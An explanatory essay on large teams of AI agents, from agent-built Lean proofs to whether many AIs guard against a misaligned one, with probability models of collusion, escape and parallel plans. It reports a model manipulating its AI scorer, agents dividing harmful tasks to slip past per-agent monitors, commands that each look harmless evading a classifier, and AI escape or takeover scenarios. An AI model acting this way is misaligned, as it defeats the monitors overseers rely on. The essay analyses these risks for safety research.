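Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Before the run with 1,000 agents, Anthropic had used dozens of agents to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded on a platform named Prove2Me, which kept a graph of the statements still to prove and how they depended on one another. Agents could see which pieces were ready to work on, and each proof had its own file,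 so they rarely interfered with one another's work.

Agents that communicated also caught mistakes that Lean could not. Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it doesn't detect that a statement is false, so agents could waste days trying to prove one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which exposed several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's planned argument. The second agent worked through the objection, accepted it and dropped the plan. Isolated agents can't correct each other this way, and the correction worked partly because the second agent could verify the objection itself.

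The later run that Martin describes had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher setting priorities. It used about a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one seventh as long. The run shows that general tools can keep a very large team organised. The shared database also let identical agents choose different work, because each could see which tasks the others had claimed. The comparison doesn't show that 1,000 agents are better than dozens, because the later team had a newer model, a list of milestones and 47 results already proved in the first project.

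At first, 100 agents ran on one machine, and more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Martin and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own virtual machine, so that one agent could no longer exhaust the others' resources.

The same separation served as a safety measure. No agent had internet access, and a single gateway carried all its traffic to the model, the shared code and the database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. The classifier can stop a dangerous command in time, but harm could also come from many commands that each look harmless. A later review has a better chance of noticing such a pattern, but by then the commands have run. One agent's false note in the shared database could also still mislead the other 999. In a proof, Lean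 limits the damage to wasted work. A team managing a power grid through such a database would need some other check to keep a false note from affecting live equipment.

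## Whether many AI systems protect against a misaligned one

An agent might also write a false note on purpose. A misaligned AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, and a capable one may work around checks that would catch an honest mistake. One proposed defence is to have many powerful AI systems, so that if one goes wrong, the others can stop it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about human misuse in 2015, saying that if everyone has AI, no small group can have "AI superpower". Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, quotes Musk and then examines the argument as it applies to AI systems that escape human control.

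The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, support the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose each new superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one defeats the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many coexist, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may survive with their help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many superintelligences are safer than one, as long as they don't fight lasting wars in which people become casualties.

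The argument has five premises, and they matter for three grid reviewers as well as for a world of superintelligences:

1. Misalignment is not shared, so when one system goes wrong, most of the others stay sound.
2. The sound systems can detect the unsound one.
3. They are able and willing to stop it.
4. Unsound systems do not cooperate with each other.
5. Sound systems do no harm by interacting.

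### Whether systems share the same misalignment

The thought experiment works only if the AIs' values are largely independent. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of 20 independent AIs is aligned is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If all 20 are copies of one model, the chance is still 10%.

Copies of a model share any unintended aim that training gave it. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that even misalignment that appears only in particular situations can be highly correlated across copies. Copies that work on the same code or visit the same website can meet the same trigger, and they can pick up bad behaviour from one another. A large group could therefore start misbehaving at the same time without planning to. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family.

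Different models from one developer are likely to share training data, methods and the staff who decide which behaviour to reward. Bostrom sees one advantage in having a single developer, which could keep its AIs evenly matched so that none overpowers the rest. However, the control failures of these AIs are more likely to coincide.

Models from different developers offer the best chance of independence, though perhaps not a very good one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that few companies can afford to build leading models, that their training data overlap heavily, and that models may be trained on text that other models wrote. The shared data may even include a common cause of misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in training data can be self-fulfilling, so that training on text about misaligned AIs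 makes a model more likely to be misaligned. Any developer that trains on public text could have this problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* concludes that models from different providers can still form a monoculture, in which a shared failure looks like several systems confirming one another.

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, but tests of this don't measure how often the models share an unintended aim. Researchers quoted in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* hold that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and favour a diverse ecosystem of AIs that correct one another. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, the AIs would need to have different flaws to correct one another.

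### Why voting repeats a shared value error

Voting can remove random mistakes, but a value error biases every reviewer that has it in the same direction. Suppose training taught all three grid reviewers to care too much about keeping customers supplied, and each therefore approves 80% of the changes that would leave a dangerous line running. If their occasional refusals are independent, a majority approves 90% of these changes. Voting overrules some of the refusals, which were correct, so the group pursues the wrong aim more consistently than a single reviewer would. Requiring unanimous approval lowers the rate to 51%, but if every reviewer always approves such changes, neither rule blocks any of them.

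Better information usually reduces mistakes, because a reviewer that misread a simulation can change its verdict once it reads it correctly. But a reviewer with the wrong aim may understand the simulation perfectly and use it to find changes that serve that aim.

Ordinary testing can also miss the problem. If only one proposal in 1,000 triggers the shared aim, the panel's average error rate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. That small increase is reassuring only if such proposals stay that rare, and a misaligned agent that writes proposals as well as reviewing them could produce many more.

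### Whether the others would notice

A system trying to avoid correction has a reason to appear aligned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it gained control, and warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent. Other AIs might detect misalignment better than people because they can read far more of a system's output, but some hidden messages and flaws escape any inspection. Anderson adds that when several agents divide a harmful task among themselves, monitoring one agent at a time may not reveal the harm.

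An AI system can try to manipulate the AI that monitors it. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would receive the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another AI would do the scoring, and never when told that a person would. Some attempts produced a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. The 4% rate is weak evidence about ordinary models because the documents had taught this one how to manipulate a scorer, but the researchers had not told it to do so.

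False accusations are a problem too. Suppose 5 of 100 AIs are misaligned, and monitoring flags 80% of the misaligned ones and 5% of the aligned ones. On average, it will flag four misaligned AIs and almost five aligned ones. If any AI could shut down another on suspicion, more than half of the shutdowns would be mistakes. Mistakes would also become more common as the number of monitors grew, because a single monitor's error would be enough to cause one (the unilateralist's curse). A flagged AI therefore needs a further check before anyone shuts it down, but the delay gives a misaligned AI more time to act.

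### Whether they could stop it

The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* turns this part of the argument into a simple model. It supposes that developers can tell an AI to look after any given person's interests, and create many such AIs for different people. Each of $n$ AIs has an ability $x$, drawn independently from the same distribution, and each tries to escape control with probability $p$. The others catch it if their combined strength $C$ exceeds its ability:

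$$C = a \cdot \max_M \left( M^{-c} \sum_{m=1}^{M} x_{(m)} \right)$$

Here $x_{(1)}, x_{(2)}, \ldots$ are the abilities of the other AIs, from highest to lowest, and $M$ is the number that work together. The collaboration cost $c$ determines how much strength they lose by doing so. At $c = 0$ their abilities add up, and at $c = 1$ or above a group is no stronger than its best member. The asymmetry $a$ is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching the escaping AI, for example because that AI can hide its intentions and choose when to act.

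If the AIs can't usefully combine and $a = 1$, only the most capable one can escape. The risk of catastrophe is then $p$, whether there are two AIs or 200. If more capable AIs are also more likely to go wrong, adding AIs raises the risk, because the most capable member of a larger group tends to be more capable.

The effect of cooperation is easiest to see when all the AIs are equally able. An escape then fails if

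$$a\,(n-1)^{1-c} > 1$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.5, so an escaping AI needs only half the strength of those trying to catch it, and $p$ is 5%.

| Number of equally able AIs | Risk of an escape if c = 0.5 | Risk of an escape if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 40% |
| 30 | 0% | 79% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

Each AI added to a group is another that might escape, and this increases the risk until the group is large enough to catch an escaping AI. Depending on how much effort collaboration takes, having ten AIs can either remove the risk or raise it eightfold, and nobody knows how much effort it would take for superintelligent systems.

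The essay itself assumes that AIs have unequal abilities and uses a range of guesses for the unknown numbers. The average value of $p$ is 5%, $c$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the typical value of $a$ is about 0.37. Improvements multiply an AI's ability instead of adding to it, so the gaps between AIs widen over time. An AI one standard deviation above the typical one is 2.7 times as able early on and about 24 times as able in the later scenario.

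In the early scenario, the risk with ten AIs is below 15% in 95% of the simulated cases, and with 200 AIs it is very probably below 1%. But under the same guesses about $p$, a single AI's risk would also be below about 15% in 95% of cases, so using ten does little to lower the high end of the range. In the later scenario, risks above 10% remain quite likely even with 200 AIs. The essay recommends redundancy while superhuman AI is in its early stages but predicts that the protection will weaken, perhaps quickly.

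These results assume that AIs go wrong independently and never help each other when they do. The formula even counts AIs that have gone wrong among those that help catch an escapee. Suppose instead that, with probability 0.4, a single draw determines whether all the AIs go wrong, as in the mixture model for the grid reviewers. There is then a 2% chance (0.4 × 5%) that they all go wrong together from this shared cause. Adding more AIs can't reduce that chance, because no sound AI would be left to intervene.

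Timing matters as well as strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two power-seeking AIs, the first of which attacks as soon as it can. If the second starts with a lag of $L$, and attack and defence take times $A$ and $D$ to prepare, the first wins when

$$A < L + D$$

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, a rival that is 15 days behind finishes its defence on day 25 and survives, but one that is 60 days behind is too late. Even with no lag, the first AI wins if attack is quicker than defence. The model leaves out bargaining and assumes that an attack always succeeds against an unfinished defence, but it shows that developing several AIs doesn't guarantee that several of similar power will exist later.

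The aligned systems also have to act against the misaligned one. An AI that serves one user may have no instructions to protect anyone else, and its own user would bear the losses from a confrontation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an aligned AI might not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Even a balance among AIs may not protect people. Bostrom notes that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

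### Whether misaligned systems would cooperate

Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. The systems don't need to share ultimate aims to collude. If 20 misaligned AIs would all get more of what they want by removing human control, they have a reason to work together first and compete later. They may not need to exchange messages, because copies of one model could each reason that the others will probably make the same choice, and cooperate on that basis. Much simpler programs may already collude in effect. After German petrol stations began to adopt automatic pricing software, profit margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors.

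Anderson describes recent incidents in which AI agents coordinated in ways nobody had authorised. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others, though these agents may already have been inclined to misbehave.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that developers can prevent collusion among AI systems by design. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes many AI services with limited tasks in place of one general agent, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates and updates the argument. Collusion is harder among many systems with different training, information and goals than among a few similar ones, especially if the systems communicate only through narrow channels, make one-off decisions, and can't observe one another's choices. Developers also have practical reasons to build systems this way, since diverse critics find more faults and a fixed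 model without memory gives more stable results.

Drexler applies this to large projects by separating four jobs. Some AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan with advice from other AIs, which compete to point out problems. Specialised agents carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule, and another set of AIs monitors the work and reports to people. On the grid, the system that proposes a new relay setting could not apply it, and a critic that had never communicated with that system would look for reasons to reject the setting. No single system needs to be trustworthy, because a deception works only if the others cooperate.

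Drexler also stresses that collusion should fail if even one participant refuses. Suppose ten AI critics examine a dangerous plan, and each has an independent 80% chance of joining a deception. If any one critic can expose the plan, all ten must join for the deception to succeed, which happens about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a majority of six is enough to approve the plan, the deception succeeds 97% of the time. If all ten critics are copies that always make the same choice, it succeeds 80% of the time under either rule.

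One objection is that much more intelligent systems may find a way to cooperate that their designers didn't foresee. Another is that if intelligence is divided into services, either the services are too limited to do what matters, or one of them is capable enough to pose the whole alignment problem. Drexler replies that the argument about collusion doesn't assume limited intelligence, since it concerns the systems' incentives and what they know about each other. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it doesn't show that any particular design prevents it. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well AI safety methods withstand collusion.

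Drexler's conditions also differ from how developers often build agent teams. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem shared a database and worked together over many steps, both of which favour collusion. Restricting communication would make collusion harder, but it would also reduce some of the benefits of teamwork, such as agents correcting one another's arguments.

### When sound systems harm each other

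Hammond and colleagues describe two other categories of failure that can occur even when every system is working for its user as intended. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it because their actions don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without making any other worse off.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. Although each model followed a good rule, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This is a problem for relying on diversity for safety, because the differences that prevent systems from failing at the same time can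 also prevent them from coordinating.

As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents shared a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested avoided exhausting it only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but greater ability doesn't remove the incentive to take more than a fair share. A group of agents can also act less ethically than a single agent running the same model, as the AI consultancies and coding teams did.

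### One power or many

Whether a world of many powerful AIs is safer also depends on the alternative. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could prevent arms races and solve other problems that independent powers can't solve together. But if it goes bad, Bostrom warns, "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run country may fall behind its neighbours, lose its people to them or copy what works elsewhere, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours, and surveillance could make it permanent.

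In the later paper, Bostrom worries more about worlds with many competing powers. Some future technology might make attack much easier than defence. If anyone with a powerful AI could engineer a devastating microbe, each additional power would raise the chance that someone releases one, as in the unilateralist's curse. Competition could also make safety impractical, because a developer that needs six months to finish a control system may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Bostrom is also concerned about the AIs themselves, if they can suffer, because competing owners would have strong incentives to copy digital workers until each earned barely enough to pay for its own electricity and hardware.

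Rivalry might still restrain a misaligned AI. Among the situations that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models, an AI that people can't punish but that must compete with rivals for human output is less bad for humanity than one with no rivals. But this restraint may be fragile. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) notes that two misaligned AIs might race to confront humanity first to gain an advantage over each other, and that one AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the arrangement.

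Bostrom describes a more hopeful version in which many AIs with different goals compete for human customers, as companies do, and none is strong enough to take over alone or in a coalition. That comparison leaves out the state, which enforces the laws that companies compete under. Without an authority strong enough to regulate the AIs, Bostrom thinks people might be more like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which sought safety by attaching themselves to a stronger power. A singleton could also contain many independent agents under one set of enforced rules. On the grid, the operator can be the authority that enforces the rules if it keeps the power to replace reviewers and shut them down, and the reviewers can't take that power for themselves.

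## Trying several plans at once or committing to one

Extra reviewers can reject a bad plan but can't supply a better one. If a grid operator's only plan for an overloaded line is to reroute electricity, and reviewers reject it because it won't work, the line is still overloaded. Preparing several plans can protect against this, as long as the plans really differ.

### Another attempt or another plan

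Repeating a plan helps if the first attempt failed by chance, but not if the plan doesn't suit the problem. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an older language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempted 128 mathematics problems and succeeded on an average of 27% of its attempts. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer 96% of the time. With the model's actual success rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding another model, Gemma-7B, would have helped little, since the two models struggled with largely the same problems.

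If three agents each draft a scheme for rerouting electricity on the grid, they are mostly repeating one plan. Rerouting electricity, raising output near the demand and getting large customers to use less are different plans, because a problem that defeats one may not affect the others.

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic argument for developing different plans at the same time in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Early estimates of cost and performance are too unreliable to show which design will turn out best, but preliminary work is cheap compared with a finished system. Nelson therefore argued that a developer should start several designs and drop the weaker ones as the estimates improve.

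Suppose each design is equally likely to cost $60 million or $100 million to complete, and only a prototype shows which. A developer who builds one prototype and continues with that design expects to pay $80 million. Building two prototypes and choosing the cheaper design lowers this to $70 million, before counting the cost of the extra prototype. With three prototypes it falls to $65 million, and with four to $62.5 million. If each extra prototype costs $4 million, the second and third are worth building and the fourth isn't. At $12 million each, even the second isn't worth building.

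*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's researchers likewise found that the benefit of extra designs falls quickly after three or four. The best number also depends on the cost of a trial. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) finds that when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, cheaper trials justify running more of them. AI agents make drafting a plan very cheap, so an operator can afford many drafts, but finding out whether a plan works may still be expensive.

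Nelson thought parallel development was most suitable when a project needs a large technical advance and there is no time to try one approach after another. Without that time pressure, it may be better to do more basic research before developing anything.

### Rival routes to the atomic bomb

Nelson's main example was the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, while plutonium was a new element that reactors would have to produce. Scientists knew so little that their estimate of the material needed for one bomb could be wrong by a factor of ten. In 1942 James Conant, one of the project's leaders, considered five production methods equally promising and warned that discarding some of them might mean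 "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

The project therefore pursued uranium and plutonium together. For uranium, it soon narrowed the separation methods to two, one using electromagnets and the other forcing gas through porous barriers. It also considered several bomb designs. In the "gun" design, an explosive charge fires one piece of material into another. In the implosion design, explosives crush a core from all sides. The Los Alamos laboratory put most of its effort into a plutonium gun and had a small group study implosion as a backup.

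By the summer of 1944 both the uranium and plutonium routes were in trouble. Neither separation method had enriched uranium enough, and plutonium from a reactor turned out to fission spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples had. In a gun-type bomb, this plutonium would start reacting before the pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory within two weeks to concentrate on implosion. For uranium, the project revived a third method, thermal diffusion, which it had earlier rejected. It then connected the competing methods so that each plant enriched the uranium a little further before passing it to the next. Lenfle stresses that this was possible because every method made the same product, and that earlier theories had overlooked combining rival approaches.

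The Hiroshima bomb was a uranium gun design, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium and implosion. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The two large separation plants cost around half a billion dollars each, the plutonium works almost $400 million, Los Alamos about $74 million, and the thermal diffusion plant about $16 million. Keeping a second bomb design open was thus cheap, as Nelson's argument requires, but the project also accepted the much larger expense of building rival factories at full scale to save time.

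The uranium gun alone would have provided one bomb in August 1945, without plutonium or implosion. But the plutonium proved usable only with implosion, and combining separation methods very probably saved the uranium route. Nobody could have known this in 1942. The Manhattan Project is still a weak guide to how often parallel plans help, because it is famous for having succeeded and had almost unlimited resources.

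### Shared assumptions and added dangers

Suppose an operator has five plans for a difficult task, and each independently has a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

Now suppose that all five depend on one assumption, such as an untested simulation being accurate, and that the assumption is true half the time. When it is true, each plan works 60% of the time. When it is false, none does. Each plan still has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one works is only

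$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^5) \approx 49.5\%$$

No number of similar plans could raise this above 50%. This is common-cause failure again, with plans in place of components.

Carrying out a plan can also do damage. If each plan independently has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the risk from carrying out all five is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

| Plans carried out | At least one works, independent | At least one works, shared assumption | At least one disaster |
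|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 4% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 6% |
| 5 | 83% | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 18% |

With the shared assumption, a fourth plan adds about 1.9 percentage points to the chance of success and about the same to the chance of disaster. It is worth carrying out only if success would do at least as much good as a disaster would do harm. A fifth plan adds 0.8 points to the chance of success and 1.8 points to the chance of disaster.

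Operators should therefore judge parallel study and parallel execution separately. An operator can have agents simulate five ways of relieving a line and then carry out one, at a 2% risk of disaster instead of the 9.6% risk of carrying out all five. If that plan fails, the operator can try the next. Trying up to five independent plans in turn, and stopping when one works, gives the same 83% chance of success as trying them all at once, or slightly less if a disaster ends the effort. This takes about 2.8 plans on average and carries a 5.4% risk of disaster. It is also slower, and there may not be enough time during a cascade. Study can cause harm too, since some tests use live equipment or produce information that is dangerous in itself.

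### Choosing among many attempts

A good plan among five helps only if somebody can tell which one it is. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct attempt exists, multiplied by the chance that the checker selects it. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer to 98% of the mathematics problems, but a majority vote among its answers was right for only about 43%.

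A checker that accepts or rejects each attempt can also set a limit. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are good, $\tau$ the chance that the checker accepts a good one, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a bad one. If attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard, the chance of ending with a good attempt after up to $N$ tries is

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

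Here $s$ is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. As $N$ grows, the chance of success approaches but never exceeds $\tau p/s$, the share of accepted attempts that are good.

Suppose an AI agent keeps drafting grid changes until the single reviewer, with its usual 10% error rates, approves one. The table compares an easy job, where 30% of drafts are safe, with a hard one, where 2% are.

| Drafts allowed | Easy job, safe change approved | Easy job, dangerous change approved | Hard job, safe change approved | Hard job, dangerous change approved |
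|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 69% | 18% | 7% | 39% |
| 20 | 79% | 21% | 14% | 77% |

The reviewer's accuracy stays the same, but each new draft gives it another chance to approve something dangerous. An agent that learns from rejections could do more harm, because it may learn what gets past the reviewer.

Rao, Yu and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then had human experts examine accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of these answers to be false successes on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two AI judges looked for the same errors, but one reported only about half as many as the experts and the other about a quarter, so an operator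 who relied on either would have underestimated the problem.

When accepting a wrong result would do enough harm, even a few more attempts can be unwise. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write short programs until one passed a set of tests, then checked it with much more thorough tests. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing were free, and for some weak models with heavy penalties it was zero.

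*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one attempt repeatedly from generating new attempts. Repeated checks can make a verdict more reliable, but, as with votes, their errors need to be independent. AI judges often make the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test got past at least six of eight AI judges. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) identifies the worst danger as errors that a model tends to make and its checker tends to miss, because such errors can pass one check after another.

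### A checker that rejects every false proof

For a computer-checked proof, $f$ is effectively zero, so the limit on success disappears and extra attempts can only help. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math used this property on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

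People first divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Lead agents broke down the hardest arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote code. An agent that needed an unproved result could hand it to another agent. The agents worked so fast that rechecking their code became a bottleneck, and engineers had to build a new storage system to keep up. So even a checker that makes no mistakes can limit how many attempts are useful at once.

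The agents also found 34 noteworthy departures from the published proofs, besides many small slips. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. The team had started from a 1986 proof by John Walter, but the agents found a counterexample to one of its claims. The theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Switching to a later generation of proofs would have brought in a lot of new material, so the team instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the original work. They suggested another route, and the AI proved a new theorem to complete it.

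Lean could reject the faulty argument but couldn't supply a better one. It also can't verify that a formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant, so people still have to check the definitions and the final theorem. Most plans have no comparable test, and a proof checker can't confirm that a simulation describes the real grid.

### Portfolios of AI safety methods

AI developers face a similar choice when they combine methods for making a model safe. As with reviewers, extra methods add little protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

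Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. The table gives their judgements for five:

- Human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and AI feedback uses an AI's ratings instead.
- In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
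- Representation engineering alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept costly safety measures | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| AI ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Safe |
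| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Safe | Vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Safe | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Narrow bad training causes broad misbehaviour | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

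The first three methods require few resources and are easy to combine, but they share most of their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last condition defeats both. The remaining two methods, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" and a scheme in which people divide every task for weaker AIs, fail under fewer conditions but would sacrifice much more performance or require much more labour.

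Dung and Mai call these judgements about future systems exploratory and uncertain. A "safe" entry means only that the condition poses no special threat to the method. If debaters collude, for example, only representation engineering is left of the two methods, and it can still fail for other reasons.

Even so, their advice to favour methods with unusual weaknesses has a sound basis. Suppose three methods each fail 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from one condition that defeats all three. All three fail together about 5% of the time, and adding a fourth method of the same kind would barely change that. Adding a different method that fails 20% of the time but is unaffected by the condition would cut the figure to about 1%, so a developer would do better to add the less reliable method.

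This assumes the methods work together, which is uncertain. Some methods build safety into a model while it acquires its abilities, and others change it afterwards. Dung and Mai also warn that training with representation engineering could teach a model to deceive more effectively, which might weaken other safeguards. They suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case a particular danger appears.

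### The case for one plan

The 83% chance of success from five plans assumes that each gets all the effort it needs. With a fixed budget, each may get only a fifth. If that lowers a plan's chance of working from 50% to 10%, the chance that at least one of five independent plans works is 41%. This is less than the 50% chance from a single fully funded plan, so the operator should put everything into one. Competition can also produce too many attempts. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents an economic model in which some duplicated research is worthwhile under uncertainty, but competing firms may do too much of it.

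Plans that could each work alone can also fail when carried out together. Suppose a power line is overloaded by 100 megawatts. One agent raises output near the demand by 100 megawatts, and another gets customers to use 100 megawatts less. Either action could relieve the line if other plants reduced their output by the same amount. If each agent leaves that reduction to the other, supply exceeds demand by 200 megawatts. A single plan would include the reduction and make one agent responsible for it.

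Large projects also need consistent decisions. In the early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem that Martin describes, agents lost track of the work even though they had a common goal. A Chinese team working on part of the classification of finite simple groups let agents do independent tasks in parallel but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that this was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks, so the team could benefit from many agents while committing to one overall plan.

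A team can commit to one plan while keeping another available. When Oppenheimer stopped work on the plutonium gun in July 1944, he kept the essential staff and equipment so that work could resume within a month. The measurements behind his decision were new and could have been wrong. Similarly, an operator who commits to rerouting electricity can keep a tested plan for cutting demand, and decide in advance how overloaded the line must be, and for how long, before switching to that plan.
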